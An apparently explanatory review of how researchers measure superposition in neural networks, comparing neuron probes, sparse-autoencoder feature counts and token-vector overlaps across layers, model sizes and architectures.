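# Comparing measured superposition across layers, model widths and architectures

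## Features, superposition and the quantities compared

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this part of the image contains a curve". Earlier researchers had speculated about superposition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks whose features they had chosen. It matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by studying its parts, because inspecting the parts one by one will not find the features if there are more features than parts.

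Researchers have tried to measure how much superposition trained networks contain. They have compared early layers with late ones, narrow networks with wide ones, partly trained networks with fully trained ones, and one architecture with another. These comparisons use several quantities, some of which have nearly the same name.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network computes in steps called layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A common choice in this literature is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as one of these weighted sums and its activation as the value it takes on a given input.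 A layer with 500 neurons thus turns each input into a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. A layer's width is its number of dimensions.

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

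A researcher can measure superposition at several sites in the same layer, and these sites do not all have the same width. In Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters, the residual stream has 512 dimensions, and so do the vectors that attention and the MLP add to it. The MLP's hidden layer is wider, as it is in nearly all transformers. "Width" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to the residual stream or the MLP's hidden layer.

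The sites also differ in whether they have a privileged basis, which is Elhage and colleagues' term for coordinate axes that features are encouraged to line up with. The MLP's hidden layer has one because its nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream has none, because one could in principle rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis, while other authors use it for any dimension.

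### Features and interference

The term "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they concede that it is slightly circular. There is no agreed list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers have to make every measurement on such a model without one.

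The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, by which each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature i has the value fᵢ on some input and the direction wᵢ, the activation vector is approximately the weighted sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

To read feature i back, a later layer can take the dot product of h with wᵢ:

wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

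The first term is the desired value, up to a known scale. The rest is interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other features with overlapping directions. Interference is zero when the directions are mutually perpendicular (orthogonal). But a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer has more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. A common measure of how much two vectors overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them, called the squared overlap. It is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors along the same line.

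Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a small example with colours. Suppose a network has two dimensions in which to represent the amounts of red, green and blue. It can place the three directions at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has a cosine of −1/2 and a squared overlap of 1/4. No three directions in a plane have a smaller largest overlap. However, different colours can then land on the same point. A dark red, with one third red and no green or blue, lands on (1/3, 0). So does a salmon colour with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because the green and blue contributions together cancel two thirds of the red.

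Sparsity removes the ambiguity because, if at most two of the three amounts are ever nonzero, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one colour. The scheme can then no longer represent salmon or white. The amounts are easiest to read when only one is nonzero. Red alone at strength t gives dot products of t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so the recovery is exact. When all three are present in equal amounts, the vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that input from an empty one.

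The number of directions that are almost perpendicular, within some fixed tolerance, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network learns to use these directions to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five through a ReLU. When the features were present on every input, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

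These features were independent of one another, which real features rarely are. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network on records of which of 10,000 common words occur together in passages from Wikipedia. Words that tend to co-occur received overlapping directions, and the overlap helped because the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. The directions for the months formed a circle. The effect was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. Two vectors can therefore overlap heavily without causing a large reading error, because the error also depends on how often the two features occur together and on how later layers read them.

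### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. When a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without having more features than neurons, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why using an example with two features and two neurons.

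If two features in a two-neuron layer lie along the axes of neurons 1 and 2, each neuron responds to one feature and both are monosemantic. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees changes w₁ to (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ to (−1, 1)/√2. Neuron 1's activation is then (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and neuron 2's is (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so each neuron responds to both features and is polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because w₁ and w₂ remain orthogonal. The dot product of the activation vector with w₁ is exactly f₁, with no interference from f₂.

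Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition for reasons other than rotation. The survey describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random initial weights can place two features on the same neuron, and a training penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there even when other neurons are free. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence about superposition unless other evidence rules out these explanations. It is even weaker evidence in the residual stream, where the axes have no special status.

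### Sparse autoencoders

If features do not align with individual neurons, researchers have to find the features' directions. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few when features outnumber dimensions. Researchers therefore usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions.

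Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the basic form. Given an activation vector x, the SAE computes a longer list of numbers z and then a reconstruction x′:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec z

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

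loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises the total activation of the latents, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. Increasing λ forces more latents to zero but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The L0 is the average number of latents active per token or other input position. Some later designs drop the activation penalty and fix the number of active latents directly. The TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the others to zero.

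The number of latents is the dictionary size, which the researcher also chooses. Dividing it by the width of the measured layer gives the expansion factor. The dictionaries that Bereska and colleagues used for Pythia-70M have 32,768 latents for 512 dimensions, an expansion factor of 64. Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Shi and colleagues report that roughly 12 million of them were live. Neither the dictionary size nor the number of live latents is the number of features, because an SAE can split one feature into several latents, and a narrow latent can activate in place of a broader one on some of the broader one's cases. A latent is a candidate for a feature. Showing that the network represents the corresponding property, let alone uses it, takes further tests.

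### Effective features and features per dimension

Counting every latent that ever fires would give a latent that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires constantly. Bereska and colleagues weight the count by use. They run many inputs through the network and the SAE, add up the activation of each latent, and divide by the total over all latents. This gives latent i a share pᵢ, and the shares sum to 1. From the shares they compute the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, and take its exponential:

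H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = exp(H(p))

F is the number of effective features. Dividing it by the width N of the measured layer gives the features per dimension, ψ = F/N.

For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and its dictionary has three latents. In a sample of text, one latent fires on 10 tokens at strength 5, another on 25 tokens at strength 1, and the last on 5 tokens at strength 5. Their total activations are 50, 25 and 25, so their shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.5 × ln 2 + 2 × 0.25 × ln 4 = 1.04, which gives F = 2.83 and ψ = 1.41. If the three shares were equal, F would be exactly 3. F falls towards 1 as one latent's share approaches 1. In general, F lies between 1 and the dictionary size. Ecologists use the same formula to express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same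 entropy.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the observed features without interference, so they take ψ above 1 to mean superposition. F can never exceed the number of latents that fire, so if F is larger than N, more than N latents fire and their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Because of splitting, however, those latents may not represent that many features. Directions can also overlap when ψ is below 1. Four latents in two dimensions with shares of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 give F = 1.34 and ψ = 0.67, but four directions in a plane have to overlap. F can also be smaller than the number of neurons needed to avoid interference. In the earlier case F is 2.83, but the three latents need three neurons because each needs its own perpendicular direction. F summarises how evenly the SAE spreads its activation and does not take into account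 the angles between the latents' directions.

The paper describes F as a proxy for representational complexity and recommends comparing values obtained under identical settings rather than treating any of them as a literal count. F tracked known features in toy models, but it also changes with the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

### Three ways of measuring

Elhage and colleagues could measure superposition more directly in toy models, by reading the feature directions from the weights. A direction's length is near 1 if the model represents the feature and near 0 if it drops it, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of features represented. They divide the number of dimensions by this sum to get the "dimensions per feature". In a trained language model the true directions are unknown, so researchers use one of three substitutes.

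Tests on neurons record which inputs activate individual neurons, and sometimes how switching a neuron off changes the output. Measurements of overlap use the angles between vectors that the network stores, typically one for each token in its vocabulary, on the assumption that each vector represents a feature. Counts from dictionaries, which include F and ψ, measure how many latents of a fitted SAE are active or how evenly activation spreads over them. The rotation example applies mainly to tests on neurons, because rotating all the vectors together does not change the angles between them.

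### The packing degree

The definition of superposition suggests measuring how many features a later layer could recover, but none of the three measures quite that. Prieto and colleagues include recovery in their definition. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of another feature in the set, and if a single decoder can recover the values of all of them to a stated accuracy. A decoder here is any rule that estimates the feature values from the activation vector. Accuracy is the share of a feature's variance that the estimate explains, usually written R².

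Shi and colleagues turn the definition into a quantity, the packing degree. It is the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions for a stated class of decoders and a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means that more features can be recovered than there are dimensions. Because the definition requires overlap, a layer that gives every feature its own perpendicular direction has no superposition and scores 0 rather than 1.

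In the worked example, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h. It is wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel and h is 0. The explained variance for each feature is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 for p = 0.05. The best linear decoder explains exactly half of the variance, however rare the features are. At p = 0.05 and a threshold of 90% explained variance, the same layer with the same features therefore has a packing degree of 2 with the ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one.

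The same example shows how the packing degree can differ from ψ. A dictionary with two latents, one for positive values of h and one for negative values, reconstructs this layer perfectly. The two latents have equal shares by symmetry, so F = 2 and ψ = 2. If the features become common, with p = 0.5, the shares remain equal and ψ is still 2. But half of all inputs now give h = 0, and for those inputs no decoder can determine whether both features are present or neither is. The best possible estimate explains only half of each feature's variance, and the packing degree at 90% accuracy drops to 0 for every class of decoder. The SAE's loss does not reflect this failure because it measures how well the activations are reconstructed, not how well the features are recovered.

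There is a practical reason why the literature reports ψ all the same. To compute a packing degree one needs the features, their directions and their joint frequencies. An experimenter sets all of these in a toy model, but nobody knows them for a language model. ψ requires only a fitted dictionary and a sample of text. (Readers who go to the survey should know that its symbols differ: there ψ stands for a decoder and F for a set of features.)

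## Neurons by layer and model size

Tests on neurons need only a record of the activations in an MLP's hidden layer, not a dictionary. Much of the early evidence about superposition in real language models came from such tests in 2023, on models that are small by current standards. The results from that year conflict on which layers share neurons among the most features, and work from 2025 and 2026 has only partly resolved the conflict.

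### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success does not show whether the layer represents the property with one neuron or with thousands. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to k neurons and varied k.

To probe for French, for example, they labelled passages in several languages as French or not, ran them through a model and recorded each neuron's average activation on each passage. Then they chose k neurons from one layer and trained a logistic regression on those neurons alone. The simplest way to choose neurons is to rank them by the difference between their mean activation on French text and on other text. A slower way is to start with many neurons, train the classifier, drop the neurons with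 the smallest weights and train again. They tested the classifier on new passages and repeated the procedure for other layers and for values of k from 256 down to 1.

Each probe's score is its F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. If a probe on one neuron scores almost as well as a probe on 256, that neuron tracks the property closely. If the score keeps rising as the probe uses more neurons, the information is spread over several neurons. Averaged over models and properties, with the best layer for each, probes on the top neuron by mean difference scored 0.832 and probes on the top eight scored 0.890. Probes on random neurons scored 0.573 with one neuron and 0.755 with eight.

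A probe score that rises with k is not in itself evidence of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. A layer could have one monosemantic neuron each for living people, women and soccer players. A probe for the combination would then do badly with one neuron and well with three.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The smallest has 12,288 MLP neurons in total and the largest 524,288. The probes covered more than 100 properties in ten groups. Some were properties of whole passages, such as the natural language, the programming language or the source of the document. Others concerned single tokens, including parts of speech, verb tense, capitalisation and position inside a LaTeX formula. The probes also covered compound words and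 facts about people, such as their occupation. Some properties had no sparse representation. A probe for false factual statements needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy, and they suspect that it detected unexpected words rather than falsehood.

### Phrases in early layers and contexts in middle layers

The evidence for superposition comes from 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their parts. Each probe had to distinguish the full phrase from text containing only one of its two words. In the early layers, many single neurons did this almost perfectly.

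However, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider sample of text. One neuron in layer 1 of Pythia-70M fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its strongest activations don't show this variety. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. This works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two of these features are never present at once and their activations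 never add up to a false reading of a third. Gurnee and colleagues think that early layers use such combinations to turn tokens into larger units of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons.

Other neurons appeared to respond to a single feature. Probes for languages and document types found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that fire almost exclusively in one context, such as French text, code in the Go language or US patent documents. One neuron in Pythia-1B fires on the word "return" only in Go code. Fixing the French neuron of Pythia-70M at zero raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average and hardly changed its error on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same experiment raised the error on French text by only 0.2%.

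Gurnee and colleagues call these "context neurons" but do not claim that they are monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in text in other languages, and any of these neurons could respond to a second feature too rare to appear in the sample.

### The weight statistic

A few dozen examples do not show how much superposition a whole layer contains, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of it in the weights. For every neuron in every layer, they multiplied the length of its input weight vector by its bias, the constant the neuron adds to its weighted sum. A large negative bias keeps a neuron inactive unless the input strongly matches its weights.

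They derived the expected trace from a toy model. Suppose that exactly one of n features is present at a time, with a value of 1. The model stores them as n vectors of length α, equally spaced around a circle, and reads each one back with a ReLU that has the same vector as its input weights and a bias of b. The correct ReLU should output 1 and all the others 0, including the nearest neighbours on the circle. This requires

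α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

b = −α² cos(2π/n)

With five features, α is 1.20 and b is −0.45, so their product is −0.54. With eight features, the product is −4.5, and with 100 it is about −11,400. As the vectors crowd together, the weights have to magnify ever smaller differences between neighbours, and the bias has to cancel nearly all of the resulting signal. (The formula that the paper prints for the product is in fact the formula for b alone, but both fall as n rises.)

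In the Pythia models, large weights and strongly negative biases were most common in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the first 25% of MLP layers probably use substantially more superposition than the rest.

This inference is indirect, as they acknowledge. The toy model has one ReLU for every feature and compresses the features only in the two dimensions that the ReLUs read from. It describes superposition in the residual stream, but the claim is about neurons. They expect the two kinds of superposition to occur together but did not test this. Features that are not binary and mutually exclusive may also share neurons without leaving this trace.

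Neurons without superposition can also produce this pattern. A neuron dedicated to one two-word phrase, with a weight of 1 for each word and a bias of −1, fires only if both words are present, and its product is −1.4. A neuron dedicated to a four-word phrase needs four weights of 1 and a bias of −3, which gives a product of −6. If early layers specialise in detecting phrases, their products could be strongly negative whether or not the phrases share neurons.

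### Dead neurons and token detectors

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) came to nearly the opposite view of early layers in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied the OPT family of models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use the ReLU, so the researchers could simply record which neurons were above zero on each token.

Many neurons were dead, meaning they never activated on a varied sample of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% were dead. Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the live neurons also activated less often than those in other layers.

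Some of the live neurons there were token detectors. Voita and colleagues defined a token detector as a neuron for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and which fired on at least 95% of those tokens' occurrences. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". The largest model had 5,351 token detectors.

Voita and colleagues explained the pattern by the ratio of concepts to neurons. Early layers deal with a limited number of shallow patterns, such as individual words, so many of them can have their own neurons. Later layers deal with fine distinctions of meaning, which are far too numerous for that. On this account, pressure to share neurons is lowest in the early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues thought superposition was greatest.

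The observations conflict less than the explanations do. A layer can contain neurons for single words alongside neurons that share the much larger set of phrases. The 5,351 token detectors are also a small minority in a model with more than 35,000 neurons per layer. However, the dead neurons are hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers have too few neurons. Some of them may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, as Voita and colleagues point out. Training may have left others unused, as happened in Lecomte and colleagues' networks. Dead neurons also affect any ratio of features to neurons. In a layer where 70% are dead, the ratio is more than three times as high if only live neurons are counted.

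The two studies used different model families, and small design choices can affect the results. Voita and colleagues found no dead neurons in the OPT model with 350 million parameters, and its activations lacked the sparsity they saw in the other sizes. This model normalises activations after each attention and MLP component, while the others normalise them before.

### What changes as models grow

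In the Pythia models, the number of neurons needed to detect a property fell with model size on average. Behind this average, Gurnee and colleagues found three patterns:

- Some properties, including many facts about people and some contexts, had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models.
- Others seemed to split into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, where a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for the general property then needs more neurons in the larger model.
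- Many stayed about the same, among them parts of speech and compound words.

To explain the first and last patterns, the paper cites a hypothesis that models learn features in order of usefulness, so small models already have the most useful features and larger models add rarer ones. The smallest models sometimes needed the fewest neurons for the simplest properties of text, such as those that depend only on a token's characters.

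The average trend may contain an artefact, because the largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest and the researchers reported the best layer for each property. With more neurons to choose from, the best one is likely to fit a given label more closely even if neurons in general are no more specialised. The researchers also trained probes on random combinations of a layer's neurons, which controls for how much information the layer carries about the property but not for the number of candidate neurons.

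Larger OPT models likewise had more dead neurons and more token detectors. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a similar trend in recent models, though their method relies on a learned dictionary. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. They looked for latents whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. Two thirds of the way through Google's Gemma 3 models, these latents accounted for 57.9% of all latent activations at 1 billion parameters and 82.8% at 27 billion. In the Qwen 3 family, the share rose from 47.1% at 1.7 billion to 57.7% at 14 billion.

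The share of dictionary latents in that layer that match neurons rose from 5.9% to 37.1% across the Gemma models. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute such growth to larger models having more neurons to match while the dictionary stays the same size. If the number of matching latents per neuron stays constant, this can explain only part of the rise, because the number of neurons per layer roughly tripled while the share grew sixfold.

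Automated explanations give a different result. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 first received the texts that most activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. A second language model used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that the vast majority of the explanations for 307,200 neurons scored poorly and just over 1,000 reached 0.8. Scores dropped sharply as the model being explained grew.

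A neuron can score low without being polysemantic, because it can track one property that is hard to describe briefly. If larger models split features into finer ones, they could have more specialised neurons but worse explanations. The research group EleutherAI notes that the scoring also favours broad explanations. If a neuron fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, an explanation that predicts activity on every "stop" can still correlate well with the neuron's actual activity. The trend in scores is therefore weak evidence about whether superposition increases with model size.

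### Trends with depth in later studies

Explanation scores also fell with depth in GPT-2. This could mean that neurons in late layers are more polysemantic, or that their meanings are harder for the method to find. The method explains a neuron only by the text that activates it, and a late neuron may be easier to describe by its effect on the next word the model predicts.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) also reports more polysemanticity at greater depth, in an image network. The median score in the later of two stages was above the 75th percentile of the earlier one. The highest-scoring neurons responded mostly to textures and simple shapes in the earlier stage and to parts of objects in the later one. Two stages of one kind of network are weak evidence for a general trend, and image networks have no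 equivalent of the many phrases represented in the early layers of language models.

Such scores depend on what counts as a separate feature. A neuron that fires for both the financial and river senses of "bank" may look polysemantic when it is only responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, using 407 ambiguous words. They measured how similar MLP activations were for pairs of sentences that used the same word with different meanings, and for pairs that expressed the same meaning with different words. In every model, activations were more similar when the sentences shared the word.

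They measured the size of this effect in each layer by dividing the gap by the difference between pairs that shared both word and meaning and pairs that shared neither. The ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2. A score that treats each sense of a word as a separate concept will therefore overstate polysemanticity most in the early layers, and could show a decline with depth for that reason alone.

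Shared word form may have a modest effect on the number of polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard score, 6.5% of the neurons labelled polysemantic in layer 6 of GPT-2 lost that label, and the average over all layers was 10.4%. They consider these figures lower bounds. Shared word form also does not explain why one neuron fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which share neither a word nor a meaning.

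Thresholds can also create an apparent trend across layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) withdraws its earlier version's finding that a six-layer Mamba model, which has no attention, went from 251 polysemantic features in layer 1 to 66 monosemantic features in layer 5. The revised version attributes this change to a data leak, an additional training signal and the use of a cut-off to sort features into classes. With those problems fixed and continuous scores in place of classes, all six layers were almost equally polysemantic, with mean entropies between 0.95 and 0.97, where the maximum is 1.

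Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders provide the best recent support for the early-layer findings. In Gemma 3 4B, latents that match a single neuron account for almost none of the activations in the early layers and more than half by the middle of the network. They suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic and therefore less useful to the transcoder. They caution that the early-layer figures depend on how the transcoder is initialized. In layer 22, initializing it with the neurons' own directions raised the share of latents with input directions close to a neuron's from 11% to 92%.

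They also repeated the test on 1,500 two-word phrases in newer models. The best single neuron separated a phrase from other text with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the best transcoder latents. As in Pythia, a neuron can distinguish a phrase from other text without being dedicated to it. In Gemma 4 26B, which has many alternative MLPs in each layer and therefore far more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. This fits the idea that phrases share neurons because there are too few for each phrase to have its own, although this model differs from the rest in other ways too.

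### Alignment or superposition

A rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic, so one layer could have more polysemantic neurons than another merely because its features align less well with the neuron axes. This objection applies to explanation scores as well as probes, and there is evidence that alignment strongly affects both.

Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 of GPT-2 for directions that were easy to explain, including directions not aligned with any neuron. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the search adjusted the directions to raise their scores, the gap overstates how much easier a typical feature direction would be to explain. Still, a layer can contain directions that are easy to explain even when most of its neurons are not. OpenAI also found that training with different activation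 functions improved the scores, and this improvement is hard to explain by the number of features alone.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the neuron axes are special in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B. They compared the 50 neurons that best detected each compound word with the 50 best directions from a random set of axes. The neurons did better, so the features in those layers are not arbitrarily rotated relative to the neurons. Later work on circuit tracing, which identifies the components behind a particular output, gives similar evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits of MLP neurons perform as well as circuits of SAE latents with the same number of components.

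These results rule out a complete rotation but not a partial one. In a layer with as many features as neurons, each group of three features could be rotated within a group of three neurons. Every neuron would then respond to three features, even though no features are in superposition. The neurons would still outperform random axes, because each random axis mixes thousands of neurons. Comparing layers would also require evidence that early and late layers are equally well aligned, and the published test covers only four early layers. The transcoder results suggest that alignment changes with depth, at least in Gemma 3 4B.

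A count can separate the two explanations. Suppose that each feature activates s neurons on average and each neuron responds to r features on average. The total number of links between features and neurons is then the number of features times s, and also the number of neurons times r. Hence

features / neurons = r / s

In the partial rotation, r and s are both 3, so the ratio is 1. If each feature activated five neurons and each neuron responded to 50 features, there would be ten times as many features as neurons, which no rotation could explain.

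The compound-word neurons in Pythia appear to be of the second kind. Three neurons were enough to identify "social security", and neurons of this type respond to far more than three phrases. This is good evidence of superposition in the early layers, but it does not measure the ratio. The 50 best neurons for a compound word all detected it fairly well, so a phrase may activate dozens of neurons rather than three. These neurons are also a biased sample of the layer, because the researchers found them by searching for phrases. Gurnee and colleagues argue separately that models must represent more features than they have neurons, since GPT-3 has probably learned about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million). However, that argument applies to a whole model and cannot be used to rank its layers. Ranking them would require r and s for a random sample of neurons and features at every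 depth, and none of these studies measured both.

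## Overlap between token vectors as models widen

Tests on neurons do not show how many features a layer has, but in a language model's output matrix, a researcher can list every candidate feature in advance. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary and converts the final state of the residual stream into a score for each token. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated each token as a feature and its row as that feature's direction. This requires only the model's weights, so they could compare models of very different widths without collecting activations or training a dictionary. Width here always means the width of the residual stream.

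### Scores, row lengths and overlaps

If the vocabulary has n tokens and the residual stream has m dimensions, the output matrix W has n rows of m numbers each. After the last layer, the model has a vector h, and the score of token i is the dot product Wᵢ·h, where Wᵢ is row i of W. The softmax function turns the n scores into probabilities for the next token. If h points along Wᵢ, token i gets a high score, but every other token whose row overlaps with Wᵢ also gets a nonzero score, which is interference with tokens as the features.

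Liu and colleagues measured the length of each row, because in toy models a length near zero means the model has dropped the feature. They then scaled all rows to length 1 and computed the absolute cosine for every pair. The mean squared overlap is the variance of these absolute cosines plus the square of their mean.

### Why width sets the floor

If the rows pointed in random directions, their mean squared overlap would be 1/m. To see why, take two unit vectors u and v and suppose that u is equally likely to point in any direction. Choose the axes so that v lies along the first one. The cosine between the vectors is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. The m squared coordinates of u add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same expected value, so

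E[(u·v)²] = E[u₁²] = 1/m

A typical cosine is therefore about √(1/m), which is 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096.

Training cannot improve on this by much when there are far more vectors than dimensions. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total squared overlap of n unit vectors. Consider the n × n table of their dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the vectors lie in an m-dimensional space. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when those m are equal, which gives m × (n/m)² = n²/m. This sum also equals the sum of all squared entries in the table. Subtracting n for the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives

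mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The vectors reach this floor when they are spread evenly over all m dimensions. The table below gives the floor for several combinations of width and number of vectors.

| Dimensions (m) | Vectors (n) | Vectors per dimension | Lowest possible mean squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 50,257 | 65 | 0.00128 |
| 768 | 151,936 | 198 | 0.00130 |
| 1,536 | 50,257 | 33 | 0.00063 |
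| 4,096 | 151,936 | 37 | 0.00024 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 244 | 0.00024 |

At 768 dimensions, tripling the vocabulary raises the floor by about 1%, whereas doubling the width halves it. This is because the fraction (n − m)/(n − 1) is close to 1 when the vocabulary size n is much larger than the width m, so the floor is approximately 1/m.

A fall in overlap with width is therefore not evidence that wider models have fewer features per dimension. Between the first and last rows of the table, the number of vectors per dimension nearly quadruples while the lowest possible overlap falls by more than 80%. Each pair can overlap less because the vectors have more dimensions, even though there are many more pairs.

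The total squared overlap between one vector and all the others depends on how many vectors share each dimension. Its lowest possible average is n/m − 1 for n vectors in m dimensions, or about 64 in the first row and 243 in the last. This can be calculated from n and m without looking at the weights. Both numbers are public for tokens, but n is unknown for the features of an inner layer and is what researchers are trying to find.

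### The measured overlaps

Liu and colleagues analysed four families of open models: OPT from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 from 0.5 billion to 72 billion, Pythia from 70 million to 12 billion, and the four sizes of GPT-2. They estimate that parameter count in these families rises roughly as width to the power 2.5, so OPT's 528-fold range in parameters corresponds to about a twelvefold range in width.

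The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m across these models. Liu and colleagues plotted the values without fitting a line and described them as "quite noisy". The average row length changed little with width, and no token's row had a length near zero. Because tokens also far outnumber dimensions, they concluded that the models are in strong superposition.

The overlap result shows that wider models spread their token vectors over more dimensions. If the token vectors of a 768-dimensional model were confined to 500 dimensions, their mean squared overlap would be at least about 1/500. The inverse of the mean squared overlap is therefore a rough count of the dimensions the vectors use. In a model of width m, a mean squared overlap near 1/m means that the vectors use most of the width, but random vectors would too, so it is not evidence that training produced a special arrangement.

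The spread of the overlaps is more informative. In the best possible arrangement, all pairs have the same absolute cosine, while random vectors produce a range of values. Liu and colleagues found that in most of their toy models, the overlaps between common features varied much less than those between random vectors, especially when the features had similar frequencies. The same comparison on the output matrices of language models would test whether training also arranges token vectors more evenly than chance.

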